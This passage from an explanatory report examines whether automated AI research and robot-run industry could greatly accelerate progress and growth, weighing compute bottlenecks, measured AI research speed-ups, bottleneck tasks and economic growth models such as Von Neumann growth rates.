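| Chip production | Build and run mines and chip factories with robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

These probabilities are judgements, and they leave out regulation and conflict. The slowest loop has the highest probability because twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories, even without new ideas.

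Only the software loop could run on existing machines. A company can use a better training method on the chips it already owns, but a better chip design is no use until a factory has made the chips. A factory could start on a new design within weeks, but replacing the world's stock of chips would take much longer. Davidson and colleagues infer that factories need around a year to make as many chips as already exist, because Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. Some software changes take far less than three months because they adjust a finished model instead of training a new one.

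Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can record their researchers' work and use it as training data. Chip engineers work at other companies, often learn their skills through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas on physical equipment.

### How far researchers can replace computing power

Even the software loop needs hardware, because AI researchers test ideas by training models. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how well more researchers could make up for a fixed supply of chips. If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much computing per researcher. When σ is below 1, researchers and computing are poor replacements for each other, and whichever is scarce limits the pace of research.

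The usual formula for research effort is

F = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the research labour of people and AI systems, and s is the weight on computing. Suppose that σ is 0.5, the two weights are equal, and K stays fixed at 1. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

F = 2 / (1 + 1/L).

One unit of labour gives one unit of research effort, ten units give 1.8, and a thousand give 1.998, so unlimited AI researchers would only double the company's research output. The table shows the same calculation for other elasticities.

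| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The elasticity makes less than a twofold difference with ten times the labour, but a 500-fold difference with a million times the labour. A shortage of chips could therefore matter little at the start of an intelligence explosion and still stop it later.

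In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case implies for software on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the condition from the simpler growth models still holds, and progress accelerates when λ, the return to adding researchers, exceeds β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ equals 1, there is no ceiling, but extra researchers count for less. Ho and Whitfill assumed this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and all their estimates of the returns ratio fell below 1 once they allowed for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

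### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covered one company's staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental price in one year. σ is high if companies use much more computing per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages.

With raw computing power as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing and labor was 2.58. This means that if the relative price of computing halved, a company would use about six times as much of it per employee. At that elasticity, a shortage of chips would not cap research.

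Whitfill and Wu then tried a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

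The answers are opposite because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. For example, if the price of an operation halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Over the same years, computing took a growing share of the companies' research spending. If the relevant price is that of computing, the companies were switching to something that had become cheap, which suggests easy substitution. But if it is the price of an experiment, they were spending more on something that had become expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

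Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two answers. They had better data for the model based on raw computing power. But accounting for the size of training runs changed that model's estimate, which should not have happened if the model were correct.

The data also have a crucial weakness, because Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much computing went into research each year. OpenAI reportedly spent one dollar on research computing for every three on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments was constant. The −0.10 estimate therefore reflects only how staff numbers varied with prices, and provides little evidence about whether people can replace experiments.

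The ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its 2024 research and development computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A wrong ratio would not bias σ if it were equally wrong every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

A company could get better evidence by experiment. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

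### Smaller and better experiments

Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that chips would hold back AI research less than machinery holds back a factory. He was answering Epoch AI researchers, who had used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory has no real equivalent of testing an idea on a small model. He adds that AI researchers with plenty of time to think could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and improve every other part of the software.

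Davidson therefore finds it implausible that the most unlimited researchers could speed up software progress is less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that this limit is below 30-fold. This puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. The argument rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, so a sceptic could accept a lower limit.

He has more general reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure. Economists usually estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every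 researcher were as good as the company's best, though so few guesses are weak evidence.

Davidson's most important argument is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs to research double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Progress then accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, just as it would if chips were no constraint.

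AI research can speed up without more hardware if researchers can test ideas on models of a fixed capability, which take less computing to train every year. But if each test has to use, say, 1 per cent of the computing in a company's largest training run, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run no more tests than before, however efficient its software became.

Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet he sees no sign that algorithmic progress has slowed. However, estimates of software progress are so uncertain that a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed. The number of researchers also grew over that decade. If the added researchers made up for the lost experiments, that would support Davidson's view that labour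 can replace computing, but not show that it can keep doing so for several more orders of magnitude.

Other evidence suggests that small experiments may not be enough. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small tests, and found that researchers had needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate the most important advances. If the next important advances are similar, AI researchers with only existing chips could think of them but might be unable to confirm that they worked.

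An extreme model in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix shows what would follow. Capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim that AI works this way. They suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because their training runs kept growing. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers might look for different methods and find them.

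Davidson concludes that σ is probably close enough to 1 that a fixed supply of chips would matter little until research labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Davidson and Houlden's simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also hold hardware constant. More computing has supplied about half of recent progress, so without it, fitting three ordinary years of AI progress into one would take six years' worth of software improvements. They rule out fitting 30 years of progress into one without a major change in how AI works.

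### Whether AI already speeds up its own research enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole software loop without first settling the value of σ. They ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which better AI would keep speeding up progress even if the number of human researchers and the computing used for training stayed fixed. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for this, although it seems to be strengthening.

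Their condition multiplies three quantities:

returns ratio × gain in research effort per capability point × capability points per unit of efficiency > 1.

They measure capability on Epoch AI's index. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) has raised a model's score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that the same gain in software efficiency has the same effect. They set the returns ratio at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Each new point would then have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

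To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

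ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent required. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

Some reasonable changes to the assumptions would reverse the result. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, not threefold, which would raise the returns ratio to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. The gain per point may also have risen recently above its 9 per cent average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the average over those points would be 17 per cent. On the other hand, research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the returns ratio and raise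 the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth cannot continue for long on fixed hardware, because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent and every chip that runs an AI researcher is unavailable for experiments.

Even if the condition were met, the acceleration might be short-lived. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Some of these gains are limited, since developers can put a chip's idle capacity to use only once. AI could also get better at such work without getting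 much better at learning in new situations or choosing promising research directions.

Forecasters have disagreed about the chances of a large acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, because a system could build its successor without speeding up progress threefold.

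### Recursive criticality and physical headroom

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold and adds the delay between generations. His "reproduction number" resembles the one epidemiologists use for infections. In words, it is

R = (share of the gain that gets through × gain in later research productivity) / rate at which research gets harder.

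Some of the gain is lost because AI proposals fail their tests, wait for human review or never reach the next model. Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity by 6 per cent, but half of that is lost, leaving 3 per cent. If the same improvement makes the remaining problems 2 per cent harder, R is 3/2, or 1.5, and small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If it makes them 4 per cent harder, R is 3/4, or 0.75, and the gains shrink.

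In Burtsev's basic model, extra chips and staff speed up progress without changing R. A company could therefore advance rapidly with R below 1, or slowly with R just above 1, and no one could tell which from its benchmark scores alone. Cycle length also limits the speed. With an R of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company does.

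Several companies together can pass the threshold of 1 even if none does so alone. If each gain at either of two companies produces 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, the total is 1.1. This fits Hanson's picture of many firms improving together better than Yudkowsky's of a single project.

Burtsev treats hardware as a limit on which systems anyone can deploy. In one scenario, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and software progress alone would take about 12 years to get from one to the other. Computing capacity grows by 28 per cent a year. If capacity is eight times what human-level AI needs when the software for human-level AI is ready, hardware doesn't delay superintelligence. If capacity is twice what human-level AI needs, the remaining 50-fold increase takes almost 16 years, and hardware does delay superintelligence. If it is three-quarters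 of what human-level AI needs, hardware delays human-level AI as well.

Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, much faster than the scenario's 28 per cent. At that rate the 50-fold increase would take a little over three years. The scenario also leaves out the effect of extra chips on research itself. Burtsev notes that more computing could raise R by strengthening the feedback or increasing the share of gains that get through. Separating R from hardware is a simplifying assumption of the model, so it is not evidence that AI research could manage without more experiments.

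### What AI companies have measured

AI has already helped to improve AI. For example, Whitfill and Wu credit algorithms found by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, with a 1 per cent cut in the training time of language models. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found 139 on automated research. But nearly all of the 1,250 describe systems that improve against a fixed test while people check the results, and very few describe a system that also changes its own definition of "better". AI companies may have gone further than the published research, but outsiders can see only what the companies release.

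Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that the number of merged lines per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an AI system may write longer programs than a person would, and checking them takes time.

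Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about how to continue a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. On tests of AI research skills, leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. They still fail at most complex debugging problems, which are a large part of real research.

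Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with a share of 26 per cent, because if AI did that much of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would require AI to do half of the work instantly.

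OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), argued that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat.

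Naam's objection points to a gap between how much companies use AI and how fast AI improves. Use has risen very steeply, while the leading score on Epoch AI's index has risen only slightly faster than its earlier trend. A delay would explain part of the gap, because work that Claude led in August 2026 could affect only models released later. The companies were also adding chips throughout, so even a clear acceleration would not have shown that software could sustain it on fixed hardware.

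## Whether cheap intelligence would speed up the whole economy

Premise 4 is that capable AI would multiply physical production. At AI companies, research has sped up much less than coding, and the wider economy contains far more work that software cannot do. Some economists expect AI to add about 1 per cent to output over a decade, while others think it could make the world economy double every two or three years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

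### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is a step that production cannot do without and that does not get faster or cheaper when the other steps do. Suppose a factory takes ten months to complete. Seven months go on design, contracts and planning, and three on waiting for concrete to harden and inspectors to visit. If AI did the first seven months' work instantly, the project would still take three months, so it would go only 3.3 times as fast. In general, if a share f of the time cannot be shortened and AI does the rest k times as fast, the speed-up is

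1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

When f is 0.3, AI that works ten times as fast as people gives a speed-up of 2.7 times, and infinitely fast AI gives 3.3 times. Making AI more than ten times as fast as people therefore adds little.

Spending more can ease a bottleneck, but not an absolute limit such as the energy needed to separate iron from oxygen. If the builder used ready-made concrete parts and the government hired more inspectors, the three months might shrink to one and a half. The builder could also start a hundred factories at once. Each would still take three months, but that would not limit how many the builder could finish in a year. Slow steps are a bigger problem in research, where one project often has to wait for the results of another.

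### Cost disease and weak links

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why work whose productivity grows slowly takes up a growing share of spending. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did in Beethoven's lifetime. Factory workers now produce far more per hour and earn more, so orchestras have to raise pay too or lose musicians to other jobs. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

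Work that improves quickly becomes a smaller part of the economy. About 40 per cent of American workers were farmers in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent are now. Doubling farm productivity would hardly change today's economy, though it would have transformed the economy of 1900. If AI made software and legal advice very cheap, they too could become a small part of the economy, and further improvements in them would matter less.

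Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. In their model, growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly all tasks, because people still do the essential tasks that remain. But growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones calls bottleneck tasks "weak links". The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because cold had stiffened a rubber seal, and better engines would not have saved it. Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses computing as an example. People now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

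Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included electrification, the car, antibiotics and the internet. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, calculated what would happen if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost. If those tasks now make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

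(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks instead of between researchers and chips. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Wages for work that someone could do remotely on a computer might be a third of the economy. Making all of that work free would raise output by less than a fifth.

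The economist Daron Acemoglu made a more cautious forecast in 2024, covering only the following ten years. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the total cost of each task by about 14 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over the decade. Extra investment brings the gain in GDP to around 1 per cent.

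Acemoglu's result depends heavily on these inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated an effect about ten times as large, 0.7 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Both forecasts concern AI that helps with part of today's work, not AI that could do nearly all of it.

### Deployment and the returns to intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread only as quickly as people and organisations adapt to it. After someone invents a method, companies have to turn it into products and customers have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI system with a good plan for a mine would still need money, land, equipment and permission to dig.

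Factory electrification is the usual example of slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, dated the end of the transition to the 1940s. Owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. To gain more, they had to rebuild their factories around many small motors. This is good evidence about companies that have to change existing buildings and habits. A new company that used AI managers and robots from the start would have less to change, though it would still need the same land and permits.

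Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases. He listed five things that could limit these returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to divide, and machines take time to move.
- Data may be missing. Physicists cannot choose between some theories without results from a larger particle accelerator.
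- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well.
- People set constraints through laws, clinical trials and their own reluctance to change.
- Physical laws rule some things out.

Only physical laws and some limits on prediction are absolute. Amodei expected AI to get around many of the other constraints over time, for example by designing more informative experiments. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if at least nine-tenths of the time can be shortened. Biology, with its long clinical trials, probably does not meet that condition unless regulators change the rules or researchers find faster substitutes.

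### Labour that can be manufactured

In standard growth models, investment can produce more machines but not more workers. If a company keeps buying machines for the same number of workers, each extra machine adds less output. AI and robots that could do every job would remove this constraint, because investment could then produce workers too. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in 2020 and found that growth could accelerate, in some cases without limit.

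*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as at least 30 per cent a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30 per cent, the world economy would double every 2.6 years. If energy use grew equally fast, it would take about 16 years to reach 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Their main argument is that doubling everything an economy uses would more than double its output. Twice as many workers and machines, with the same technology, should produce about twice as much. They can also do twice as much research, which improves technology, so output more than doubles and growth accelerates. Good ideas get harder to find, and an estimate for the American economy implies that doubling research effort raises overall productivity only 1.25-fold. Even so, growth would accelerate if doubling the inputs that people can manufacture raised output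 more than 1.6-fold with the same technology. Scarce land or minerals could therefore reduce the gain from doubling somewhat without preventing acceleration.

A second argument needs no improvement in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that output could grow by 30 per cent a year if the cost of an AI system able to replace one worker were at most

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is now the share of output that the economy saves and invests. With 20 per cent saved, the limit is $15,000. That is also roughly what they estimated for the hardware, using 2023 chip prices and assuming that an AI system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to match a brain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s the cost would be $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its output. However, chip prices have been falling by half about every two and a half years, and better software could reduce the cost further.

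The estimate leaves out robots, which matter a great deal for premise 4. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of a good industrial robot at about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, and each replaced one person, the economy would have to save about 83 per cent of its output. If the robots worked around the clock and each did the work of four people, the figure would fall to about 30 per cent. Machines also wear out, and a loss of 30 per cent a year would double the required saving. Cheap, durable robots may therefore be as important to an industrial explosion as cheap intelligence.

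In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a computer model that anyone can run with their own assumptions, investment in chips and research increases effective compute. This raises both the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for them, and the additional output pays for more investment. Users can make it expensive to expand production quickly, or add a resource, such as land, that investment cannot increase. They also choose how much effective compute full automation requires. The model can show what would follow from full automation, but it is not evidence that it is possible.

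Erdil and Besiroglu considered several objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. One objection is that factories cannot multiply fast enough. They reply that China's economy has grown by 10 per cent a year for long periods and by about 15 per cent in its best years, so explosive growth would require twice the best rate on record. Regulation might also prevent explosive growth, but they doubt that restrictions could hold for decades. England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, but smugglers took both abroad. They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

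Long-run history gives some support to their view. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a growth model, which included random shocks, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The larger the economy became, the faster it tended to grow, and the model's median date for infinite output was 2047. But growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts, and the figures for early centuries are very rough. The acceleration over twelve thousand years is compatible with the two per cent trend in the United States, because population growth slowed as countries became rich. If AI could supply the missing workers, growth might accelerate again.

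### A century of research in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold and the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would grow very quickly.

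Making a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort over the ten years, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches human researchers. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which is still only about a thousandth of the projected growth.

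That allowance may be the wrong kind of correction. If thinking cannot replace experiments, then beyond some point extra thinking will not speed up research at all, just as a fixed supply of chips could limit AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment very carefully, and that robots could eventually carry out more experiments. These are plausible ways to raise the limit, but nobody has measured how far they would raise it.

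They also point out that average progress does not depend on the slowest field. Mathematics and computer science could advance enough to produce a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. The average is less relevant to physical production, though, because cheaper power plants require progress in materials, energy and robotics, where researchers have to build and test things.

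### Which assumptions produce the different results

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what happens to workers and machines after AI takes over their tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that the remaining tasks get no extra labour or equipment. In a similar calculation, Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all the workers and machines move to the remaining tasks. If a tenth of tasks remain, each gets ten times as much labour and equipment as before, so output is ten times larger than in the first calculation. The table shows output under each assumption as a multiple of today's.

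| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.3, nothing moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nothing moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

The truth probably lies between the two assumptions. A programmer who loses her job can retrain as an electrician, but it takes years, and much office equipment is useless on a building site. The right value of σ is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu took theirs from studies of how easily machines replace workers. Jones and Tonetti note that estimates from such studies include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, which is different from one task making up for another.

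A 100-fold rise in output would require average growth of about 30 per cent a year if it took 18 years, but only about 10 per cent if it took 50. The rise would also require enormous numbers of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware of 2023 could run at most 100 million workers as capable as people.

Jones and Tonetti also built a model that runs over time, in which workers and machines do move between tasks and AI helps to produce ideas. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business since 1950, growth rises very slowly, to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) discusses a version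 of this work in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| AI profitably automates 4.6% of tasks in ten years (Acemoglu) | GDP about 1% higher after a decade |
| Remote computer work becomes free and nothing else changes (Jones and Tonetti) | Output 19% higher |
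| Machines improve as in past American business (Jones and Tonetti) | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Machines improve as in the computer industry (Jones and Tonetti) | Growth of almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| An AI worker costs $15,000 and can replace any person (Erdil and Besiroglu) | Growth of about 30% a year |

The lowest and highest forecasts are therefore compatible, because they are about different technologies. Acemoglu could be right about the AI of the next few years, and Erdil and Besiroglu could be right about machines that can do every job. The open questions are whether such machines will exist, how soon, and at what price.

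### How much of the gain reaches customers

Software development is the best place to measure how much output rises when thinking gets faster, because AI is good at writing code and developers leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code led developers to save 40 per cent more changes. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent.

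Later stages gained much less. MIT Sloan reported that the same developers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and produced 30 per cent more releases, the versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume between tasks. At 0.25, making half of the work free would raise output by 26 per cent if people did no more of the other half, and 2.5-fold if they moved all their time and equipment to the other half. Releases might therefore rise further as teams spend less time writing code and more time testing it. But more releases might not lead to more use, because customers have limited time for new apps.

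Data on the whole economy are much less informative. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) notes that estimates of AI's effect on growth still come mostly from economic models, because large-scale use began recently. National accounts may also miss improvements in quality and time saved, though the error might be small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014.

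Even a clear rise in productivity growth could be temporary. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare AI with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour permanently, but growth returned to its old rate once most people had one. A dynamo can lead to many other inventions, and a microscope can make research more productive, so their effects on growth last longer.

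### Why partial automation says little about full automation

In the table, most of the increase in output comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.3 and all resources free to move between tasks, automating half of all tasks would raise output less than threefold, while automating 99 per cent would raise it 720-fold. If companies automated the same number of tasks every year, growth would be slow for a long time and then very fast. We would therefore expect modest growth now even if full automation were on the way.

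Jones and Tonetti found the same problem in their model over time. In the version based on past American business, they compared a future in which people always do 3 per cent of tasks with one in which machines eventually do everything. The two futures are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, but growth eventually slows almost to nothing in the first and becomes explosive in the second.

The history of computers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth. The estimate is rough, partly because they asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when. Still, it suggests that improving a machine adds little once the task it does is cheap, and that growth depends on giving machines new tasks. A 100-million-fold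 improvement in computing is therefore compatible with steady 2 per cent growth, and does not show how an economy would respond to machines that could do almost anything.

Rapid progress in coding does not show that full automation is near, because tasks that need manual work, legal authority or another person's trust may take much longer to automate. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep doing some work for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia, running a kindergarten class and rewiring a renovated building.

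Some of these tasks would hold back GDP without holding back heavy industry. A steel mill can double its output even if teaching kindergarten becomes no more productive. Rewiring an old building is closer to the work that mines, factories and power plants require, so robots that could do it reliably would be better evidence for an industrial explosion than another large gain in coding.

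## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

If robots could do every job in mines, factories and construction, industry could manufacture its own workers, and an industrial explosion could begin. Unlike an intelligence explosion, it would not require superhuman AI. AI no cleverer than a competent electrician would be enough, as long as it was cheap and could control suitable machines.

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first, because data on physical work is expensive to collect and building millions of robots would take years.

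### The Von Neumann growth rate

Once machines do all the work, growth depends on how quickly factories can produce more factories. The usual measure is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines. In a year, one machine can make either 20 tonnes of steel or one new machine, which takes 10 tonnes of steel. A tenth of the machines wear out each year, and labour is free. The table shows three ways to use 300 machines.

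| Machines making steel | Machines making machines | Steel (tonnes a year) | New machines | Worn out | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 0.23 a year |
| 100 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 30 | 0.57 a year |
| 150 | 150 | 3,000 | 150 | 30 | 0.40 a year |

A shortage of steel leaves 150 machines idle in the first row, and half the steel goes to waste in the third. The middle row has the best balance, so the Von Neumann growth rate is 0.57 a year. These rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the rate, or 1.2 years.

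Suppose every machine needs a robot to operate it, and a robot takes a fifth as much steel and machine time to build as a machine does. The same factories can then produce only 167 machines a year, each with its robot. The growth rate falls to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years.

With many industries, the same balance becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

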